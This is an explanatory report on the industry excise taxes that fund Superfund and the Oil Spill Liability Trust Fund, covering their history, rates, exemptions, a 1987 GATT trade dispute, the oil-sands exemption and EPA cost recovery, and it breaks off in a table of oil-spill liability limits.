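# Industry excise taxes behind Superfund and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

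## The two cleanup funds and the taxes that feed them

The United States has two federal funds that pay for pollution when the company responsible does not. Superfund, created in 1980, pays to clean up hazardous waste sites. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the response to oil spills and for certain damages. Both have drawn money, with long interruptions, from excise taxes on the chemical and oil industries. An excise tax is a tax on the sale, use or import of a particular good. These taxes are a fixed amount per ton of chemical or barrel of oil, and the rate does not depend on how careful a firm is.

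### Love Canal and the 1980 law

Superfund grew out of a chemical dump at Love Canal, a ditch in Niagara Falls, New York, left over from a failed power scheme of the 1890s. The Hooker company dumped 20,000 tons of chemicals there over eleven years, starting in 1942, according to the Justice Department's *Occidental to Pay $129 Million in Love Canal Settlement* (1995). The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *NPL Site Narrative for Love Canal* (1983) gives a slightly higher figure of over 21,000 tons. In 1953 Hooker covered the canal with earth and handed the land to the city's school board. A school and about a hundred homes were later built there.

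By 1977 Love Canal residents were complaining of strange substances in their basements. *The Love Canal Tragedy*, by the EPA's regional administrator, Eckardt Beck (1979), described waste drums surfacing in back yards and counted 221 families who had moved or agreed to move. The first money to arrive was public. President Carter approved emergency aid in August 1978, which by Beck's account was the first such aid for anything other than a natural disaster. New York State and the federal government spent about $45 million at the site between 1977 and 1980, two thirds of it on relocating residents and testing their health.

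By then, federal law had begun to regulate new waste, but liability for old waste was what Beck called a "missing link". Sites had changed hands over the years, and nobody had a reliable way to work out who owed what. In *Hazardous Waste Disposal Letter to the Speaker of the House*, Carter asked Congress for a cleanup programme financed partly by fees on producers of hazardous chemicals. In a later statement, *Solid Waste Disposal Act Amendments of 1980*, he said the principle was to clean up old dumps first, argue in court afterwards about who should pay, and keep a fund for sites where no responsible party can be found.

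On 11 December 1980, President Carter signed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), the law behind Superfund. At the signing, he said the fund's money would come "primarily from industry", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Signing Into Law the Comprehensive Environmental Response...* (1980). The act did not deal with oil pollution as Carter had proposed, but he said he understood that Congress meant to take up a similar fund for oil the following year.

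Hooker's successor, Occidental Chemical, could pay for the cleanup of Love Canal, but it did not settle until December 1995, sixteen years after the government sued in December 1979. The settlement was for $129 million, of which $101 million repaid cleanup costs and $28 million was interest. A standing fund is most needed where no company can pay, but it can also finance cleanup during litigation against a company that can.

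### The Exxon Valdez and the oil fund

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in a budget act of 1986 but did not authorize anyone to collect revenue for it or spend from it, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The Congressional Research Service (2006) credits the spill with inflaming public opinion and spurring Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act. President George H. W. Bush (1990) signed it on 18 August 1990.

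The fund probably collected its tax for some months before it was allowed to spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) dates the tax to 1 January 1990, at 5 cents a barrel, and the statutory notes on the legal reference site CustomsMobile cite a 1989 act that set that date. The Coast Guard's history looks wrong in tying revenue collection to the August 1990 act.

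The two laws cover different substances. CERCLA generally excludes petroleum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), and the Oil Pollution Act covers it. The EPA runs Superfund, which typically deals with newly discovered old pollution that will take years of planning to remove. The U.S. Coast Guard runs the oil fund, which, according to the agency's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*, typically deals with sudden spills that need an immediate response.

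### Trust funds, responsible parties and three kinds of liability

A federal trust fund is a Treasury account to which a law credits particular receipts. The section of the tax code that creates the oil fund describes it in similar terms. Such a fund has little in common with a private trust, since Congress can change both what goes in and what comes out. Earmarking means reserving the proceeds of a tax for one purpose, as Congress did when it directed the oil spill tax to the oil fund. General revenue is federal tax money that Congress has not earmarked, including most personal income tax. After the Superfund taxes lapsed, general revenue paid for most of Superfund's budget.

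A responsible party is a company or person legally liable for a contaminated site or a spill. At a waste site, responsible parties can include past and present owners and operators, the firms that generated the waste, and the haulers who chose where to take it. Occidental was a responsible party at Love Canal. An orphan site is a contaminated site whose responsible parties are gone or cannot pay, such as a metal-plating shop whose owner dissolved the company years ago and left drums in the yard. Often only some of the parties are missing, and officials call their part of the bill the "orphan share".

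Courts have read CERCLA's liability very broadly. It is strict, so a party owes cleanup costs even if it was not negligent. A landfill operator who followed every rule of the day must still pay when the drums leak. Liability is also joint and several, so the government can collect the whole bill from any one liable party. If three firms used a dump and two have gone bankrupt, the third may owe everything, though it can sue any other liable party that still exists for a contribution.

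Finally, the liability is retroactive, so it covers waste dumped before the law existed. Hooker had stopped using Love Canal by 1953. A federal judge still held Occidental liable in 1988 for costs that governments incurred both before and after the 1980 act, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Firm Held Liable for Cleanup of Love Canal* reported.

These rules shrink the orphan problem, since a missing firm's share falls first on the firms that remain. They cannot end it, because they work only when at least one party is present and solvent.

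### The judgment-proof problem

A cleanup bill may arrive decades after the dumping. By then the company may be bankrupt or dissolved, or nobody may know whose waste it was. Oil spills present the same problem sooner. The U.S. Coast Guard says that in nearly half of spills the official in charge cannot identify the source or a responsible party, and that many onshore facilities are abandoned or uninsured. Unknown polluters are therefore common, although their spills could well be mostly small, so their share of the gallons spilled or dollars spent may be lower.

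A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, which economists call judgment-proof, not only leaves bills unpaid but also has less reason to be careful. For example, a company worth $10 million might have storage tanks with a 1 per cent chance each year of a leak that would do $100 million of damage, an expected harm of $1 million a year. If better tanks would remove the risk at a cost of $500,000 a year, society as a whole would gain from installing them. But the company cannot lose more than the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it saves money by keeping the old tanks.

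The same reasoning holds for any numbers. A firm with assets *A* that causes harm *H* with probability *p* expects to pay

*p* × min(*A*, *H*),

that is, the probability times whichever of the two sums is smaller. Liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Once the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets, making the harm ten times worse adds nothing to the firm's expected bill.

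Large companies, by contrast, have plenty to fear from liability because they can pay. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP and the other responsible parties directly paid roughly $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service warns in the same briefing that a comparable spill by different parties could have a different outcome. A small operator with one ageing well, for example, would be unlikely to have the money.

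A cleanup fund pays the unpaid bill, but on its own it does nothing about the old tanks, because the company in the example loses its $10 million in a leak whether a public fund or the neighbours bear the other $90 million.

### Four ways to charge for danger

Whether a charge can also make firms more careful depends largely on when they pay and how the amount is set. A charge can be due before harm, even if nothing has gone wrong, or only after harm occurs. It can be a flat levy, which is the same per unit for every firm, or a risk-rated charge, which rises and falls with the harm expected from the firm that pays it. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of charge.

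| | Flat levy | Risk-rated charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | The excise taxes behind Superfund and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | A car insurance premium, which is higher for a driver with a record of crashes |
| **After harm** | The charge, equal for each large reactor, that US nuclear operators owe if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers | The damages that a court orders a driver to pay after a crash |

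Court damages belong in the risk-rated column, even though they depend on the harm that actually happened, because before any spill, a firm twice as likely to cause one expects to pay twice as much. This holds only while the firm can pay, so it excludes judgment-proof firms, which lack the assets to cover the damages.

Superfund fits the category of flat charges collected before harm less neatly than the oil fund does. The oil spill tax built up money for future spills, but much of what Superfund cleans up was in the ground before Congress passed the law, so for those sites the tax comes long after the harm. It still counts as a charge before harm in the sense that no particular event triggers it. A chemical maker owes the tax on its next ton whether or not anyone finds another contaminated site. The tax is also flat only in a limited sense. Rates differ by chemical, and bigger producers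 pay more in total, but two firms that sell the same amount of the same chemical owe the same tax.

Both funds combine a flat levy on industry with liability for responsible parties, and the levy covers costs that liability doesn't. Companies pay the levy before any harm occurs, and the amount doesn't depend on how much harm they cause. When the government recovers its costs from a responsible party, as it did from Occidental, that party pays after the harm and in proportion to it.

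### The four taxes

Four taxes have fed the two funds, three of them excise taxes. A single section of the tax code imposed both the petroleum tax and the oil spill tax on the same barrel of oil, but The Tax Adviser, a journal for accountants, points out that they finance separate funds. The petroleum tax has applied again since 1 January 2023, according to the IRS's *Petroleum tax* page. The oil spill tax expired three years later, and the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that only the petroleum tax still applied to each barrel.

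The corporate environmental tax, which Congress added in 1986, was the only one of the four on income. A company owed 0.12 per cent of its alternative minimum taxable income (a special measure of profit) above $2 million, even if it had never handled a hazardous substance. Congress left this tax out when it brought back the chemical and petroleum taxes in 2021 and 2022.

| Tax | What it falls on | Fund it feeds | In force in December 2026? |
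|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical tax | 42 listed chemicals, and imported substances made from them | Superfund | Yes |
| Petroleum tax | Crude oil and imported petroleum products | Superfund | Yes |
| Oil spill tax | Crude oil and imported petroleum products | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | No; expired 31 December 2025 |
| Corporate environmental tax | Corporate income above $2 million | Superfund | No; expired 31 December 1995 |

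## What is taxed, at what rate, and who sends in the money

When Congress wrote the Superfund law in 1980, more than 43,000 chemicals were in commercial production. The chemical tax applies to 42 of them, all feedstocks, the basic chemicals from which industry makes most of the rest. Ethylene, for example, is made into polyethylene, which is made into plastic bags. The petroleum tax applies even earlier in production, to crude oil. Neither tax applies to hazardous waste or to finished goods made in the United States.

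### Why Congress taxed feedstocks

The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works first planned to charge fees on wastes and hazardous end-products. Its July 1980 report, reprinted in *Superfund* (Needham and Menefee, 1983), explains why it changed its mind. The original fees would have applied to at least 260,000 firms, even with several hundred thousand very small ones exempted. The committee thought such a system would be impossible to administer and hard to defend in court, and it feared the fees would push firms to act in ways that harmed the environment. A charge on 46 basic materials would have fewer than 1,000 payers.

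Those few payers were at the start of almost every supply chain that ended in hazardous waste. The committee found that virtually all such waste came from primary petrochemicals, inorganic raw materials or petroleum. The final law taxed 42 chemicals and crude oil. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) also gives efficiency as the reason for the choice.

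Eleven of the 42 taxed chemicals are petrochemicals, such as ethylene, benzene and methane. The other 31 are inorganic and took more judgement to choose. According to Deloitte's *Implications of the revitalized Superfund tax for chemicals*, senators in 1979 wanted materials that were hazardous in several forms, dangerous if spilled, produced in large amounts, and able to make other elements more hazardous.

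The drawback of taxing so far upstream is that the firm that pays the tax is often not the one that polluted. An ethylene maker with a clean plant helps pay to clean up solvents dumped by a customer's customer. The committee accepted this because it expected the ethylene maker to pass the cost down the supply chain to the firms that produce the waste.

### How closely the rates follow the waste

According to the committee reports, Congress used evidence about waste to divide the tax among three groups, with 65 per cent of the total coming from petrochemicals, 20 per cent from inorganic chemicals and 15 per cent from petroleum. The reports do not support Deloitte's stronger claim that Congress based each chemical's rate on how much of that chemical turned up at hazardous waste sites.

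The split seems to have been based mainly on the waste factories were producing around 1980, and less on what was already in the ground. The Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985) attributes the split to the proportions of waste found at the sites. But the 1980 report, which is more detailed and closer to the decision, cites surveys of the hazardous waste that industry was generating each year. They showed about three parts of organic waste to one part of inorganic. The committee then added a share for oil because waste oils were so common in dumps.

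Within each group, the rates followed price. The formula appears in GATT's *United States* (1987), the report of a panel that heard a trade complaint about the taxes. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the treaty that governed most world trade before 1995.) For each chemical,

rate per ton = min(ceiling, 2% × wholesale price in 1980),

where the ceiling was $4.87 for petrochemicals and $4.45 for inorganic chemicals. The formula fits most of the rates but probably not all of them. Chlorine's $2.70 implies a price of $135 a ton, which is believable. Potassium hydroxide's 22 cents implies $11 a ton, which is not, so Congress probably held a few rates below even the 2 per cent cap.

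The formula does not include toxicity. A ton of mercury carries the same tax as a ton of nickel and a lower tax than a ton of butane.

| Chemical | Tax per ton in 1995 | Tax per ton now |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene, benzene, butane and most other petrochemicals | $4.87 | $9.74 |
| Mercury, arsenic, cadmium, nickel | $4.45 | $8.90 |
| Methane | $3.44 | $6.88 |
| Chlorine | $2.70 | $5.40 |
| Sulfuric acid | $0.26 | $0.52 |
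| Potassium hydroxide | $0.22 | $0.44 |

The Senate bill would have let officials revise the rates after three years to match the harm the fund was actually paying for. The House preferred fixed rates. The Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Legislation (H.R.85...)* records that the Ways and Means Committee replaced an adjustable fee in one companion bill with a fixed excise tax. The final law also wrote the rates into the tax code, where only Congress can change them. The highest and lowest rates were the same in 1995 as in 1985, and they doubled when the tax returned in July 2022.

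Although the tax rate doubled, consumer prices more than tripled between 1980 and 2022, so the tax on a ton of ethylene is now lower in real terms than it was at the start. The 1980 committee had expected the economic impact to fade because the fee was not indexed to inflation, and counted this in the scheme's favour.

### From the sale of a chemical to the tax return

A manufacturer, producer or importer owes the chemical tax when it sells or uses a listed chemical, according to the IRS (2022). A plant that makes 1,000 tons of ethylene and sells it to a plastics company owes $9,740. It would owe the same if it used the ethylene to make plastic itself, because use counts as a sale. The plant deposits the money twice a month and reports the tax each quarter on Form 6627, which it attaches to the general federal excise tax return. The plastics company and its customers don't send in any of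 the tax.

Butane and methane are exempt when burned as fuel, so the tax on them is due only when somebody uses them for something else. That user, who may be well down the supply chain, has to report and pay it.

Manufacturers can use some listed chemicals to make others, such as sulfuric acid to make zinc sulfate. To prevent double taxation, the Finance Committee explained, the maker of the second chemical gets a credit for the tax already paid on the first, up to the amount it owes on the second.

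The exemptions take a good deal of the listed tonnage out of the tax. Mayer Brown's *Chemical Superfund Excise Taxes Reinstated, Increased and Expanded by US Infrastructure Act* (2021) sets them out:

- **Fuel.** Methane and butane are exempt when burned, and so are the other petrochemicals when they go into motor, diesel, aviation or jet fuel. A ton of benzene that ends up in petrol owes nothing, while a ton that becomes plastic owes $9.74. The crude oil behind the petrol still bears the petroleum tax.
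- **Farming.** Ammonia, nitric acid, sulfuric acid and the methane used to make ammonia are exempt when they go into fertilizer or animal feed.
- **Coal.** Any listed chemical derived from coal is exempt.
- **Recycling and pollution control.** The tax spares chromium, cobalt and nickel recovered from solid waste in the United States, and sulfuric acid that a plant produces only as a by-product of its air pollution equipment.
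- **Processing.** Certain metal compounds that exist only briefly during smelting are exempt, as are mixed hydrocarbon streams that contain listed chemicals.
- **Exports.** The 1980 law taxed exported chemicals. Since the 1986 law they have been exempt.

Few of these provisions were made for environmental reasons. The Finance Committee did want metals to be recycled rather than sent to landfill. But it proposed the export exemption to protect American trade, and the 1980 committee adjusted the fees for copper and fertilizer because its analysts expected economic trouble in those industries.

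### Imported substances

The original tax did not cover imported products made from taxed chemicals. Imported ethylene bore the same tax as domestic ethylene, but a foreign firm could turn ethylene into polyethylene abroad and ship it in untaxed. American chemical companies complained to the Finance Committee in 1985. The committee sympathized but decided that a tax on derivatives, which might have to cover even plastic bags, would be too costly and complex to run. Congress still included a tax on listed imports in the 1986 law, and it took effect in 1989.

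The importer pays the tax on imported chemical substances when it first sells or uses them. The first list had about fifty substances, including styrene, vinyl chloride and polyethylene. The Treasury can add a substance when taxed chemicals make up more than 20 per cent, by weight or value, of the materials used to make it. The threshold was more than 50 per cent until the 2021 infrastructure act lowered it, which brought in products with a much smaller taxed component. By June 2022 the list had 151 substances.

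Industry requested many of the additions. Importers and exporters may both petition the IRS to list a substance, and a listing lets exporters recover the tax on the chemicals in the goods they ship abroad. Deloitte reports that dozens of firms petitioned between 1990 and 1995, mainly for this reason. Each successful petition also made the substance taxable for anyone who imported it.

The rate on an import copies the tax that a domestic manufacturer would have borne on the ingredients. Take ethylene dichloride, a liquid used mainly to make PVC plastic, which is on the statutory list. It forms when ethylene combines with chlorine, in the proportion of 28 parts to 71 by weight. One ton therefore takes about 0.283 tons of ethylene and 0.717 tons of chlorine. At the official rates for those two chemicals, the tax is

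0.283 × $9.74 + 0.717 × $5.40 = $6.63 a ton.

The tax on a cargo of 10,000 tons would be about $66,300. Real plants waste some of their inputs, so a rate that reflects actual production would be slightly higher.

An importer may do this calculation itself or use a rate the IRS has prescribed for the substance. If the importer supplies no calculation and the IRS has set no rate, the tax is 10 per cent of the cargo's appraised value. For ethylene dichloride worth, say, $300 a ton, that would be $30 a ton, more than four times the calculated tax. Importers therefore have an incentive to find out what their suppliers used, which may be difficult when the recipe is a trade secret.

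### The petroleum tax and one refinery's bill

The petroleum tax applies only once to each barrel. Refinery operators pay it on the domestic crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on crude and products such as petrol when these enter the country. Section 4611 of the Internal Revenue Code also taxes domestic crude that is used or exported before it has been taxed, except for oil that a producer burns or reinjects on site to extract more.

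The Superfund tax on oil began at 0.79 cents a barrel, rose about tenfold in 1987, and was 9.7 cents when it lapsed at the end of 1995. It returned in 2023 at 16.4 cents. Unlike the chemical rates, the oil rate now rises with inflation each year, and for 2026 it is 18 cents, according to KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026).

A refinery that takes in 200,000 barrels of domestic crude a day therefore owes

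200,000 × 365 × $0.18 = $13.1 million a year.

Until the end of 2025 the refinery also paid the oil spill tax on the same barrels, in the same way and on the same form. At 9 cents a barrel, this added about $6.6 million a year. These sums are small relative to the value of the oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Sands and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund* (2016) put the average price of imported crude between 2006 and 2015 at about $85 a barrel, and 18 cents is roughly a fifth of 1 per cent of that.

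### The corporate environmental tax

By 1985 Superfund needed far more money, and the Finance Committee did not want to raise it all from the same two industries. The committee called abandoned waste a "broad societal problem" and worried that higher tax rates on chemicals would damage trade. It proposed a tax of 0.08 per cent on the sales of manufacturers that sold more than $5 million a year.

Congress instead chose the corporate environmental tax, which was 0.12 per cent of a company's income above $2 million. A company with an income of $52 million owed 0.12 per cent of $50 million, or $60,000, whether it made pesticides or sold insurance. This tax was the furthest Congress moved from making likely polluters pay. Congress repealed the provision in 2014, after it had lapsed.

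### The trade dispute of 1987

The 1986 law also set two oil tax rates, 8.2 cents a barrel for crude received at American refineries and 11.7 cents for imported oil and petroleum products. Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, complained under GATT, which forbids countries to tax imports more heavily than similar domestic goods.

The United States did not deny the 3.5-cent difference but argued that it was too small to matter, at about 0.19 per cent of the price of a barrel when oil prices moved by 30 cents within a single trading day. It estimated that the difference would reduce American demand by only about 900 barrels a day, out of 16.4 million. Mexico answered that the difference would cost it about $8 million in 1987, and the complainants asked why the United States could not remove the difference if it was trivial.

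The panel ruled against the United States without deciding whose numbers were right. It reasoned that the rule protects the terms on which imports compete, regardless of trade volume, so even a very small discriminatory tax violates it.

The EEC challenged the tax on imported chemical substances under the polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. It argued that the tax was a charge for pollution, which Congress had placed on products only for convenience. Making a chemical in Europe polluted Europe, and the producer had presumably already paid for that pollution through European taxes or regulation. The EEC argued that charging again at the American border made foreign firms help pay to clean up American firms' pollution. It objected on the same grounds to the exemption for American exports, because making them did pollute the United States.

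American officials replied that the taxes were meant mainly to raise revenue and were not meant to change how firms behaved. They pointed to the corporate tax, which also fell on companies that did not pollute. An EPA official had likewise told senators in 1979, in testimony that Needham and Menefee reprint, that the fee was "not designed to be a deterrent" and that liability was meant to serve that purpose. The Americans also argued that an imported chemical can pollute when thrown away. The EEC had a fair answer for some of the goods on the list, saying that polyethylene is no harder to dispose of than candle wax.

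The panel upheld the import tax because, under GATT, a country may charge imports the equivalent of a tax on domestic products, whatever the tax's purpose. The panel therefore declined to decide whether the chemical tax served an environmental purpose or fitted the polluter-pays principle. It added that GATT allows but does not require a country to follow that principle, for instance by taxing imports less because they were made elsewhere.

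The panel was concerned that the import tax charged importers who gave no data 5 per cent of value, which could far exceed the tax on any domestic equivalent. It let the charge stand because the Treasury had the power to prescribe fairer rates and the United States said the charge would "in all probability" never apply. Congress doubled the charge to 10 per cent in 2021. When the IRS issued its guidance in June 2022, shortly before the tax resumed, it was still working out the rates that would make the charge unnecessary.

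Congress was slow to correct the petroleum tax. In January 1988 the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, said the government accepted the ruling and would either change the law or offer compensation, according to SUNS's *U.S. to Accept Panel Rulings on User Fees and Superfund* (1988), a report in a Geneva trade bulletin. By September the government had failed to persuade Congress and was offering to negotiate compensation (SUNS 1988). In November 1989 Canada complained that the Senate had dropped the correction from a budget bill, according to GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1989). By then, Canada and the EEC were asking for permission to retaliate. Congress eventually set a single rate of 9.7 cents for domestic and imported oil, between the two old rates, and the tax has treated both alike ever since.

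### Why oil-sands crude escapes the oil spill tax

Much of the oil that the United States imports from Canada starts as bitumen, a tar-like substance mixed with sand and clay. Producers either upgrade it into synthetic crude or thin it with lighter liquids so it will flow through a pipeline. American refineries process it like ordinary crude, and the finished fuels are indistinguishable.

In a refining company's case, the IRS considered whether the excise tax on crude oil applied to oil from tar sands. The IRS's *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (2011) noted that the tax code neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes this oil, and that the IRS had never issued final regulations on the point. It concluded that the tax did not apply, based on a 1980 House committee report which stated that "crude oil" did not include synthetic petroleum such as shale oil or tar sands. Ordinary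 crude mixed with tar-sands material remained taxable.

The Oil Pollution Act, by contrast, covers "oil of any kind or in any form". The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can therefore pay to clean up spilled oil on which no one paid the fund's tax. In 2010, for example, an Enbridge pipeline released almost 850,000 gallons of oil-sands crude into a creek that feeds Michigan's Kalamazoo River. By 2015 the company put the cost at about $1.2 billion.

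The IRS had some basis for its reading, but the law was less settled than its memorandum implied. Earth Track's *Ending the tar sands tax exemption* argues that better research would have shown that the tax covers all crude oil. The GATT case also gives some reason to doubt the IRS's reading. When Canada asked in 1987 how the tax would apply to products made from synthetic petroleum, the United States answered that the 1986 act did not address the question and that Congress or the Treasury might still settle it. The 1980 exclusion may also no longer serve its purpose. The Congressional Research Service found that several tax provisions of that era were meant to help a young synthetic fuels industry, but by 2015 American imports of oil-sands crude had reached 583 million barrels a year, three times the 2005 figure.

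At the 2015 rate of 8 cents a barrel, taxing those barrels would have raised about $47 million, compared with the roughly $499 million a year the tax was raising. The actual loss was probably smaller. The estimate counts whole barrels, but the lighter liquids that make up a quarter or more of diluted bitumen appear to be taxable. Some importers may also have paid tax on the rest. ExxonMobil said it had paid the tax on the oil-sands crude that its pipeline spilled in Arkansas in 2013. The fund also loses nothing on a spill if the responsible party pays the whole bill. The missing tax matters most when that party is insolvent or the law caps what it owes.

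The ruling is not a formal precedent, but Congress has not overturned it. In 2025 members introduced at least three bills to apply the tax to oil-sands crude, according to the Congressional Research Service. The oil spill tax has since expired, but the question still matters because the Superfund petroleum tax uses the same definition of crude oil. If the IRS's reasoning applies there too, as it seems to, the exemption could cost Superfund as much as $105 million a year, at 18 cents a barrel and 2015 volumes.

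## What the funds pay for and how they work alongside liability

Paying the excise taxes does not release a company from liability. A chemical maker that has paid the tax on every ton still owes cleanup costs if its drums leak, and an oil importer is still liable for its spills. The two funds pay when the money from liable parties is too little or comes too late. An oil spill can leave a shortfall even when the spiller is known and solvent, because the law may cap the spiller's liability.

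### How a site gets onto the Superfund list

A company that releases more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance must notify the National Response Center, the federal office that takes such reports. If drums at an abandoned metal-plating shop have leaked into the groundwater near a town's wells, the report would more likely come from a neighbour or a local official.

The EPA can do two kinds of work, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A removal action deals with an immediate danger, such as by taking away drums or moving residents out for a time. When Superfund pays, a removal action should normally cost no more than $2 million and last no more than a year. A remedial action, such as treating groundwater for decades, is slower and more permanent. Superfund can pay for remedial actions only at sites on the National Priorities List, the EPA's list of the most dangerous sites.

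To decide whether a site belongs on the Superfund National Priorities List, the EPA scores it on the amount and type of chemicals, how likely they are to spread through water or air, and how close people live. A badly contaminated site in an empty desert may score too low to be listed. By the end of fiscal 2025, the agency had completed 55,630 site assessments, according to the EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. The list then held 1,343 sites, and the EPA had deleted another 459 after cleanup. The states are mainly responsible for sites not on the list.

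Once the shop is on the list, engineers study how far the contamination has spread and compare possible remedies, and the public can comment on the EPA's choice. The EPA decides case by case how clean a site must be, because CERCLA does not specify this, and it usually applies drinking water standards where people might drink the water. The cost of cleaning up a site is therefore unknown when the site is listed.

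### Finding someone to pay

Meanwhile, the EPA looks for responsible parties. Investigators search old business records and interview people who remember how the shop operated. Suppose they find that the plating company no longer exists, but that a large manufacturer gave waste to a small haulage firm, which chose to take it to the shop.

The EPA usually tries to negotiate first. If the manufacturer settles, the government can promise not to sue it again over the same contamination, and other responsible parties can't sue it for a contribution to the costs the settlement covers. If the manufacturer refuses, the EPA can order it to do the work, and the statute allows fines of up to $25,000 a day for disobeying. If the EPA has to do the work itself, the manufacturer may also owe punitive damages of up to three times what Superfund spent. A company that obeys an order and then proves it was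 not liable can get its money back from Superfund.

The haulage firm may ask to pay less than its share. The EPA then examines the firm's finances and can accept an amount that lets it stay in business. Firms that sent less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste to a listed site before April 2001 generally owe nothing.

Suppose the permanent remedy costs $30 million. If the manufacturer is solvent, it will probably do the work itself under EPA supervision and pay nearly all the cost. If both firms are bankrupt, Superfund normally pays 90 per cent, or $27 million, and the state pays the other $3 million. The state must also maintain the remedy afterwards, although for groundwater treatment it can wait up to ten years before taking over. If the state or one of its cities owned or ran the site during the dumping, the state must pay at least half.

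Superfund cannot pay for a remedial action, even at an orphan site, until the state has agreed to these terms. In 2021, Congress added $3.5 billion of general revenue to Superfund and exempted that money from this rule.

In fiscal 2025, responsible parties led 20 new construction projects at Superfund sites and government agencies led 27, not counting 22 at federal facilities. The EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* puts the total obtained from responsible and other private or public parties since 1980 at $52.5 billion. Of this, $44.2 billion is commitments to clean up sites, and $8.3 billion, about a sixth, repays the EPA's own costs. Liability therefore pays for cleanup mostly by making companies do or finance the work, and much less by refilling the fund.

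Some companies settle by paying cash towards future work at a site. The EPA keeps this money in a special account for that site within the trust fund and can spend it without a vote by Congress. By the end of fiscal 2025, the agency had spent or committed about $6.1 billion from such accounts.

This leaves more appropriated money for orphan sites, but the money in special accounts can sit unused for years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Management of Superfund Special Accounts* (2026) found $5.9 million in a 19-year-old account for a lead-contaminated site at Anniston. The EPA had reserved it for cleaning 11 homes whose owners kept refusing to let the agency in.

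Before the 2021 infrastructure act, the EPA could spend Superfund's tax receipts only when Congress appropriated them, so high receipts in a given year did not guarantee high spending. The act let the agency spend new tax receipts without a further vote, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Losses outside the funds

Superfund pays almost only for cleanup. It does not pay to clean up federal facilities such as military bases and nuclear weapons plants, because Congress funds that work separately through the agencies that run them. It also cannot pay natural resource damages, the compensation that responsible parties owe for harm to things like rivers, fisheries and wildlife. If those parties are bankrupt, Superfund does not pay the damages in their place.

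Superfund does not compensate people for injury either. A family that fell ill after drinking water contaminated by the plating shop could not claim its medical bills from the fund, and CERCLA does not make the responsible parties liable for them. The family would have to sue under other law, usually state law. CERCLA does fund federal studies of health risks at contaminated sites. It also allows the agency that conducts them to provide medical care in a public health emergency, but as of 2025 that agency had never declared one.

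In 1980, senators considered using the fund to pay victims' medical costs. The sponsors dropped this in the compromise that passed after the November election, most likely because they needed the votes to pass any law before the new Congress took over.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for more kinds of loss than Superfund does. It covers harm to natural resources and some economic losses, such as the profits a fishing business loses when a spill closes the waters it fishes.

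| Loss | Superfund | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to natural resources | No | Yes |
| Damaged property and lost earnings | No | Yes |
| Personal injury | No | No |

### Why most of the EPA's money does not come back

After the EPA pays for a cleanup, it tries to recover the cost from the responsible parties. It must sue within three years of finishing a typical removal action, or within six years of starting construction on a remedial action. The money it recovers goes back into the trust fund, where it can pay for work at other sites.

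Between fiscal years 1996 and 2024, the EPA recovered $7.7 billion of the $19.2 billion it had spent at 1,622 non-federal sites, leaving $11.5 billion unrecovered. The figures come from a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as summarized in Bureaucracy Times' *EPA Recovered Just 40% of Superfund Cleanup Costs* (2026).

The EPA had found at least one potentially responsible party at 1,491 of those sites, or 92 per cent, but it cannot always collect from a party it has identified. The company may have dissolved or run out of money, it may have a good legal defence, or it may be liable for only part of the spending. Some cases are still open, so the EPA may yet recover part of the $11.5 billion.

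At one former wood-preserving plant in Georgia, the EPA spent more than $60 million on groundwater, soil and sediment and recovered $556,004, less than 1 per cent. Officials explained the low recovery by citing weak evidence, the risks of going to court, the parties' legal defences and some parties' small share of responsibility for the contamination.

The 40 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how much polluters pay overall, because it covers only the money that the EPA spent itself. The EPA spends relatively little when a solvent company cleans up its own site, so the $19.2 billion probably comes disproportionately from sites where liability had already failed to make the polluter clean up.

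Still, the EPA may have caused some of the gap itself. In 2008 the agency's inspector general examined 58 sites and found up to $129 million unrecovered, about 44 per cent of the costs reviewed. The EPA had decided not to pursue between $30 million and $90 million of this. The inspector general asked for a way to measure how well cost recovery was working. The EPA agreed and by September 2009 had recorded the matter as closed, but in 2026 GAO found no effective agency-wide measure.

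EPA officials also told GAO that many experienced investigators had left over the past 10 to 15 years and had not been replaced. GAO did not establish how much this had cost. In 2009, GAO had found that the EPA's data did not show how many listed sites lacked a party able to pay. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the $11.5 billion is an orphan cost, which no party could have paid, and how much the agency could have collected with more effort.

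### The limits on what an oil spiller owes

Liability for oil spills is strict and joint and several, as it is under CERCLA, but the Oil Pollution Act usually limits the total. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2022) set most of the current limits:

| Source of the spill | Most that the responsible party owes |
|---|---|
| Double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $2,500 per gross ton or $21.5 million, whichever is greater |
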